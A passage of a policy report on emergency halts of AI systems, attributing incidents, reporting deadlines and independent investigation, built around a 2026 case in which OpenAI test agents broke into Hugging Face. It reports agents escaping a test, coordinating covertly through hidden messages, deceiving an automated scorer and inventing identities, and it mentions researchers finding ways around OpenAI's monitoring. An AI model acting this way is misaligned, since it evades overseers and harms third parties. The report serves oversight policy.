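For such a halt, take *L* = 20, *s* = 0 and *C* = 5, which are invented figures, and *p* = 0.29, the chance of unsanctioned AI action in the earlier worked example before a provider found a match. Halting immediately is worth

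0.29 × 20 − 5 = 0.8.

Officials who wait until they are certain of the cause avoid an unnecessary halt, but the damage continues in the meantime. If half the loss is still avoidable when they know the cause, a halt at that point prevents a loss of 10 but causes a loss of 5. There is a 29% chance that the halt will be needed, so waiting is worth 0.29 × (10 − 5) = 1.45, which is better than halting at once. If only 30% of the loss is still avoidable, waiting is worth 0.29 × (6 − 5) = 0.29, which is worse than halting at once. The two options are equal when about 39% of the loss is still avoidable.

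With other starting figures, that 29% could have been anything from 0.4% to 69%. The same calculation for that range gives:

| Probability that AI is the cause | Halt now | Wait, with half the loss still avoidable | Wait, with 30% still avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −4.9 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 4% | −4.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 29% | 0.8 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 69% | 8.8 | 3.45 | 0.69 |

With these costs, an immediate halt is a mistake whenever the probability is below 25%, no matter how slow the investigation is. At 69%, waiting makes sense only if nearly 90% of the loss will still be avoidable. The speed of the investigation therefore matters most for probabilities between these two. The calculation makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that investigators eventually become certain of the cause and are right.

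The weakest assumption is that *s* is zero. In the worked example, almost all of the remaining 71% was human-directed AI use, and stopping the model might stop that attack too. If it would avoid a loss of 10, an immediate halt is worth 5.8 + 7.1 − 5 = 7.9. Waiting until only half the loss is avoidable is still worth 1.45, because a late halt against a person would avoid a loss of 5 and cause a loss of 5. An immediate halt is then clearly better, whereas the choice was close when *s* was zero.

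The size of *s* depends on what the attacker can do without the model. A halt would stop a criminal who relies completely on the model. But the Chinese-speaking operator whom Unit 42 studied could also break into organisations by hand, and the criminals in the European exercises could have switched to the open-weight model. *s* can even be negative if the halt switches off AI that defenders are using. In the example, an *s* of −2 reduces the value of an immediate halt from 0.8 to −0.6.

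So officials should estimate the chance that stopping a particular system would stop the harm. That is often easier to judge than whether the system was acting on anyone's orders.

### What a halt cost in June 2026

The United States has already had something close to an emergency halt of leading models. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not detail the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer that day.

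No harmful incident had prompted the order. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The case can't show whether a halt would stop an attack, but it gives some idea of *C*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that two days later, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards less visible workarounds. Many of these critics wanted to use the models, so they had an interest in ending the halt, but they didn't need to exaggerate to point out that security teams had lost a tool.

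Anthropic also said that other companies' public models could find the same flaws the government was worried about. If so, the halt would have prevented little harm even if attackers had been using Fable, because they could have switched to another model.

The halt was also wider than the order, as written, required. The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic shut down access worldwide because it could not separate foreign users from the rest fast enough. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic restored global access about a week later, less than three weeks after the order.

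Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, objects that no rules described how officials could turn off such a model. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models under a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Triggers that ignore the cause

A cause-agnostic trigger is a rule that stops a system when a measured harm or anomaly passes a threshold, whatever caused it. American stock exchanges have one for the whole market. They pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pauses don't apply near the end of the trading day. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The five-second pause in futures trading during the 2010 crash was also automatic and did not depend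 on knowing the cause.

The main advantage is that people agree on the threshold in advance, when they have time to think and don't yet know whose business a halt will hurt. The European officials had no such agreement and lost time arguing. AI companies are not much better prepared. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

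Aviation regulators also ground aircraft before they know why a failure happened. In January 2013 batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within ten days, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other regulators grounded the model. Investigators had still not found the root cause when the 787 returned to service that April. Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that could contain a fire, so another failure would be much less dangerous.

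The Boeing 737 MAX is a less clear-cut example. One crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents were similar. It wanted some sign of a shared problem but did not wait to find out exactly what the problem was. However, the American grounding lasted 20 months, so a quick decision to stop can still be very expensive.

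Both models have weaknesses when applied to AI. Regulators know where every airliner is, and an aircraft on the ground is safe, whereas an AI agent may have left copies or stolen credentials on machines that nobody has checked. A badly chosen threshold can also make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a market rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Critics thought traders had rushed to sell before the next closure. A criminal who knew the threshold for an AI halt could keep an attack just below it, or cross it to switch off a victim's AI defences.

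A market circuit breaker acts on the thing it measures. If share prices are falling because people are selling, a pause in trading stops the fall for a while. A rule that stopped AI models whenever a large telephone network failed would usually leave the cause untouched, because most such failures come from faults and human errors. It would repeatedly shut down AI without restoring anyone's service.

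A sensible trigger for an emergency halt would measure what AI systems are doing. A provider could suspend an account whose agents suddenly start scanning thousands of strangers' machines, and a test operator could stop any run that reaches the open internet without permission. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal for long-running harms, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. Some of this harm is always present, so the paper recommends acting on an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution.

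Triggers like these also work when a person is directing the AI. A limit on very rapid requests would have interrupted the people behind GTG-1002 just as it would interrupt a runaway agent. It would also interrupt security testers, who do similar things with permission, so providers would need a quick way to restore the testers' access.

Automatic triggers are much harder to justify for the largest halts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes. The mildest affect at most a single data centre, the middle class restricts networks or groups of data centres, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the severe class because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic. In the formula, *C* is so large that *p* has to be close to 1 to justify an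 automatic halt.

For smaller halts, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers against accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, but step-by-step escalation under human authority against an AI that is deliberately resisting control. This makes sense in theory, since an adversary will adapt to a fixed rule. But officials would have to know which they were facing, and telling an accident from a deliberate act is one of the slowest parts of attribution. It would be safer to let the circuit breaker act first in either case and have people take over if the harm continues.

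### The case for attribution first

The strongest reason to require attribution before an emergency halt is that many halts would be futile. Switching off every AI model in Europe would not have restored power to Spain and Portugal in April 2025. It would have caused a second emergency, and it might have misled engineers, because systems that depended on AI would have started failing because of the shutdown.

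A halt can also take away AI systems that defenders need. In every run of the American exercise, some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. A halt covering all large models would have taken away even the open-weight model that Hugging Face fell back on to analyse the intrusion into its systems. Any order should therefore exempt systems used in the response, though someone would have to check that the attacker had not compromised them.

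Halting a model before the cause is known also risks blaming the wrong party. A company whose model the government shuts down will look guilty even if the order is only a precaution, and its customers may not come back. Attackers could exploit this by telling an agent to identify itself as a competitor's model, a trick that fooled simple identification methods in the experiments with decoy servers.

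A mistake about the cause is far more dangerous when officials want to punish someone. Most of the conflict in the American exercise was over whether to confront China or cooperate with it. A mistaken order to isolate a data centre can be reversed within days, but a military mobilisation against the wrong country might start a war. Retaliation should wait for strong evidence about who was responsible, but that doesn't mean containment should wait too.

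Requiring full proof before containing an incident would be too strict. OpenAI began to halt its test before it knew about the connection with Hugging Face, and people stopped the WannaCry worm months before governments blamed North Korea. In both cases, they only needed to find something they could switch off to interrupt the harm.

If a law allowed an emergency halt only after investigators had shown that an AI acted without human direction, officials could not halt an agent that criminals were using to attack hospitals, even if suspending one account would end the attack. It would be better to require reasonable evidence that a particular system is carrying out or spreading the harm. Officials could usually get that evidence from logs.

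### Widening the halt as evidence grows

The third option is to contain the harm immediately and widen the halt only if the evidence justifies it. For an intrusion, the steps might be:

| Action | Evidence needed | If a person is directing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The victim isolates affected machines and replaces credentials | Signs of an intrusion | Works equally well |
| The provider suspends an account, or the operator stops a run | A match with the victim's logs | Works until the person opens another account |
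| The provider stops one model for everyone | Harm from several accounts that narrower measures can't stop | Works if the person can't easily change models |
| The government stops a class of models | Harm from several models and failure of narrower measures | Does little if a capable open-weight model is available |

More drastic actions require stronger evidence. Responders can take the first step before classifying the incident, and when a person is directing the AI, the first two steps should usually be enough to interrupt the attack.

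A short halt can be the best choice even when a long one is hard to justify. Return to the example in which *p* is 0.29 and a full halt costs 5. Suppose that a pause costing 1 would freeze the damage while providers searched their records. If they found that AI was responsible, officials could go on to a full halt that saves 20 and costs another 5. The plan is worth

0.29 × (20 − 5) − 1 = 3.35,

compared with 0.8 for an immediate full halt and 1.45 for waiting with half the loss still avoidable. The advantage disappears if the pause doesn't really stop the damage or if the providers take too long, so an order for a pause should come with a request for the records and an expiry date.

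Narrow halts are already common. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google stopped Gemini generating images of people in February 2024 but kept the rest of the model running. In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the use of the agent program OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government agencies. A Chinese industry alliance then advised organisations to "shut down, handle, trace, and rectify" risks as soon as they discovered them, which puts stopping the system before finding the cause. These examples involved software faults and data security, so they are evidence that narrow restrictions are practical, but not that such restrictions would contain an agent trying to spread.

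Gomez and colleagues have tested a more formal staged scheme for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The first of its eight criteria is whether AI was a causal factor, which users can answer with different levels of confidence. Three kinds of incident then go straight to the highest response before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the files needed to run it), and a developer's loss of control. They reason that there may be little time to intervene, the harm may be severe and irreversible, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its consequences.

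Of the ten incidents the team tested, the scheme escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI went straight to the highest response, even though people had directed it. This is a good result because the scheme has to handle human-directed use.

The scheme's weak point is its first criterion, which excludes incidents without AI involvement. Researchers took four months to link the RubyGems flood of May 2026 to AI agents, so an official using the scheme in May would probably have discarded the case. Confidence levels help only if somebody already suspects AI, so a scheme for emergency halts should begin with the harm and leave open whether AI was involved.

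Criteria can also be hard to apply quickly. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado give the example of deciding whether an incident infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. They suggest choosing measurable substitutes for such legal tests before an incident happens.

People can disagree about how to apply even a fairly concrete scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental loss of control that corrective measures can't fix. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology put the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at level 2, which includes isolated incidents outside the laboratory. Yet level 3 covers several such incidents with a consistent pattern, and the institute had found the same pattern in all three.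 Its description of the most serious British case, in which an agent invented identities to get malicious code approved, also includes three separate warning signs, and three signs in a single case is one of the features listed under level 4. If the decision to halt a model depended on this scale, the company that owned the model would have good reason to dispute every one of these readings.

The biggest objection to a staged halt is that it may be too slow. An agent that copied itself as fast as the Slammer worm would have spread widely before a committee could approve the second step. When harm spreads within minutes, the people closest to the system need advance permission to go beyond the first step, and a later review can decide whether they were right. An intrusion that lasts days, as at Hugging Face, leaves time to take the steps in order.

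Officials must also decide when to lift a halt. Gruetzemacher warns that removing containment before dealing with the threat brings back the original danger. OpenAI had a small version of this problem when agents running on a second model used keys that earlier agents had left behind. Restoring access first to a limited group of known users, as the government did with Mythos in June 2026, would give investigators a chance to notice if the harm starts again.

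## Who investigates and how soon incidents must be reported

Officials can widen a halt only if somebody tells them what is happening. In July 2026 Hugging Face told the FBI and the public about the intrusion, and OpenAI then told the public that its own agents were responsible. The newsletter Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it eventually did.

### The deadlines

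AI laws usually require the company that developed the model to report incidents, whereas cybersecurity laws require the victim to report them. The victim often notices an incident first but knows less about its cause.

Three American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report incidents: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid. A voluntary EU code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Other laws cover reporting by organisations that are the victims of an incident. The EU has the NIS2 directive, which applies to sectors such as energy, health and digital services, and the United States has the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

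| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What sets off the duty | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, to New York State | The same | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
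| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little effect before December 2027, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident involving their model | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, since 2025 |
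| NIS2 | Organisations in the listed sectors, to national authorities | A significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Since October 2024, through national laws |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 after paying a ransom | Only once CISA's final rule takes effect |

Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finishing the CIRCIA rule.

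### Duties that assume a known cause

All three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four categories:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
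- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer can't apply the last two without working out what its model did and why. The second has the same problem, because California counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight" or evaded control. A developer might not have to report a billion-dollar attack if criminals directed its model, but it would if the model did the same damage by itself. The duty to report can therefore depend on whether a person directed the model, which is the distinction investigators find hardest to make.

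California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A developer that has seen only odd behaviour probably owes no report yet, so it has little legal reason to hurry its investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a developer to already have the information that a report is supposed to produce.

The European rules deal with uncertainty better. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and its first report can be incomplete. The provider can't alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the cause until it has informed the authorities. A company that wants to repair a misbehaving system quickly should therefore save an unaltered copy.

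Under CIRCIA, a company will have to report once it reasonably believes that a qualifying incident has happened, even if it doesn't know who was responsible. Under NIS2, the victim must say in a 24-hour warning whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, but has until the final report to give the likely root cause. Regulators could add a question to the warning about whether the victim suspects an AI agent.

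### Whether OpenAI had to report

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena wrote that month that it arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

That changed in August, when METR found that the agents had tried to deceive an automated scorer. OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute that at length. An incident may therefore become reportable only weeks after it ends, once somebody has read enough of the transcripts.

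OpenAI has also signed the EU code, but it is unclear whether the code covered the attack. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by serious harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the attacking agents also ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

Outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because the state exempts these reports from its public-records law. The next table shows when a report would have been due under different deadlines if they ran from 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of its package repository, or from 20 July, when the two companies linked their investigations.

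| Deadline | Counted from 5 July | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 July | 21 July |
| 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |
| 5 days | 10 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |

OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, so even a strict deadline would hardly have sped up disclosure if it ran from 20 July. If the deadline ran from 5 July, any of the three shorter ones would have given officials a report before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

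I doubt such a report would have prevented the attack. None of the laws in force clearly covered the events of 5 July. OpenAI was treating those events mainly as a flaw in the repository software, and its report would probably have described them that way. The state laws also require little more than the date and a brief summary, so officials might not have learned that agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

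### Air-crash investigators and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Investigators of a plane crash may also not know at first whether it was an accident or a crime. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and flight recordings. Its investigators can enter property, examine records and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony.

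The NTSB needs help from the companies it investigates, because they know the aircraft best. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to the factual work, but not lawyers or insurers. The board then writes its own conclusions about the cause. It does not decide who is legally to blame, and federal law prohibits using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so engineers have less reason to withhold information.

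If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the FBI takes over as lead investigator. An early judgement about the cause therefore affects who runs the investigation. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, and many suspected a bomb or a missile. The FBI investigated for 16 months and found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, most likely because of a short circuit.

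In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to do similar work on cyberattacks. One of its investigations covered a Chinese group's theft of American officials' email from Microsoft's servers. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft published a probable cause in September 2023 and admitted to the board in November that its account was inaccurate. Microsoft didn't correct the public version until March 2024. This is good evidence that outside questioning can improve a company's account, but the board's review took more than seven months.

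The board was created by executive order, not by law, and had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of break-ins at telephone companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, contrasts this with the NTSB, which has survived for about sixty years because Congress established it by law.

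### Six days at OpenAI

No board of this kind investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The nearest equivalent was the inquiry by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices. They agreed terms with the company on 29 July and published their report four weeks later.

OpenAI set the period METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, what their instructions were and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and how well the company had investigated. METR could therefore explain a lot about the agents' motives, but it could not assess whether OpenAI should have caught the agents sooner.

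The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. An emergency halt could obstruct later investigators in the same way, so a halt order should require the company to keep a secure copy of the model that investigators can test.

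On the first visit, which lasted two days, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,200 transcripts selected by a broader search. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an important coordinator. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its account of who was organising the agents could have been badly wrong.

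OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company that it had "dictated the terms of the audit". He also mentioned nearly 20,000 posts that agents had left on an abandoned German website. Other researchers found these posts without access to OpenAI's systems. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI's own report had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

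These criticisms are fair, but they concern OpenAI's terms more than METR's work. METR disclosed the terms, and OpenAI gave it more data on request. The public would know much less about the attack if METR had refused to take part.

### What METR wanted, and its later work

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a proposal for investigations of this kind, which METR published on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement. Under the proposal, AI companies would log incidents and open the most serious ones to independent researchers, who would either lead the investigation or review it in depth. The researchers could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they could also have part of the training data removed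 to see whether the behaviour changed.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. The inquiry at OpenAI was one such narrower investigation, and did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned changes would fix it.

METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two later reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, published on 20 October and 5 November. The November review concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Such reviews examine a company's general claims about risk but can also uncover particular incidents. Anthropic found its fourth known break-in while staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

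Investigations that depend on reading a model's reasoning may become harder. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a senator asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people couldn't clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, replied, "Minus 12 months," and said researchers had already seen reasoning like this in an OpenAI model the year before.

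### Proposals for a federal investigator

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a body like the NTSB for serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their argument that no government agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate what happened at OpenAI. The new body could demand documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR. It could investigate only certain kinds of incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

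Congress has requested information about the incident. When House members questioned OpenAI, the company referred them to a conference talk, a blog post and other published material, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar (2026). Hawley sent 16 questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear before Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, the president of METR, told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter called for companies to disclose more about their models' capabilities and about incidents. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public.

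The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and to report loss of control of a model even if nobody had been harmed. The Canary Institute interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. If that is right, OpenAI would have had to report the July escape, but a developer would still have to recognise that it had lost control before it could report it.

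The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including one that a company uses only internally. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The first order could last 45 days. But the department would have no subpoena power and no new money, so it might have to justify a suspension using whatever the developer chose to tell it.

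The largest developers, probably about five companies, would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support this in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, arguing that the public learned of the summer's incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. That is mostly true, but independent researchers linked the RubyGems flood to OpenAI's agents before the company confirmed it. The verifiers would have to warn the Commerce Department of a catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but smaller developers would have no equivalent early-warning system.

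In September, IAPP wrote in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety law before the November election. A lawsuit might force OpenAI to hand over records sooner, if it goes ahead. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed it on 29 September under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

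### Objections to compulsory investigations

Companies might search less thoroughly for incidents if finding one led to an investigation. Anthropic searched its past tests voluntarily in July, but a company that feared penalties might have left old transcripts unread. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking. They also suggest letting companies submit some information anonymously.

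Another remedy comes from American aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss usually avoid punishment for it. This could work for accidents during AI tests, but it is hard to reconcile with Hawley's proposal to make developers pay for any damage their systems cause. That liability would also give developers a motive to blame somebody else's agent. Congress could combine protection for people who report incidents with developer liability by keeping the investigator's conclusions out of lawsuits, as it does for the NTSB, while letting victims prove their claims with other evidence.

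Compulsory reporting could also affect how companies train their models. A developer could have fewer escapes to report if it trained a model not to escape, but that training might teach the model to escape only when nobody is watching. The Canary Institute's commentary raises this problem but still supports compulsory reporting.

Trade secrets also make investigations difficult. In a related assessment published in November, METR found that AI was greatly accelerating research at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative because it could have helped competitors. A government investigator could read such evidence without publishing it, but would still have to keep it secure. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

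Expertise may be the hardest constraint. Freedman and Hadfield say most of it is inside the companies that build the models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which suggests that money for outside investigators exists. However, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. A public body could hire from several organisations and require its staff to declare their interests.

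### Who could help within hours

Slowness is a good reason not to make a halt wait for an investigative board, but it is a weak reason not to have one. Different people can answer different questions at different times:

| Time after discovery | Who might have an answer | What they could tell officials |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Security staff at the victim and the AI provider | Which machines, accounts or test runs are doing the damage |
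| Days | A national cybersecurity agency | Whether other victims have the same traces |
| Weeks | An outside team like METR's | What the agents were trying to do, and on whose instructions |
| A year or more | A board like the NTSB | Which failures led to the incident, and how to prevent another |

The times are rough estimates based on the cases above. Only the first two groups are likely to help officials decide whether to order a halt. The others can help officials decide when to lift it, or what to require before a company restarts a model.

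None of the reporting laws requires AI providers to search their records for traces that a victim has found, such as stolen credentials or server names. If a national agency could order such a search, it could send the traces to every large provider at once and ask for an answer within hours. The agency would not need to know who was responsible, and the providers would not have to hand over unrelated customers' conversations.

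Victims would also need to know whom to call. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the Senate hearing that operators should have a clearer federal contact during attacks. He gave the example of an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that controls the utility's equipment, then quickly tried thousands of passwords. None worked, because the utility had replaced its default passwords. He said many smaller American utilities don't have the staff or money to monitor their networks properly.

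The providers' own monitoring may also fail. In October METR reported on a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities.
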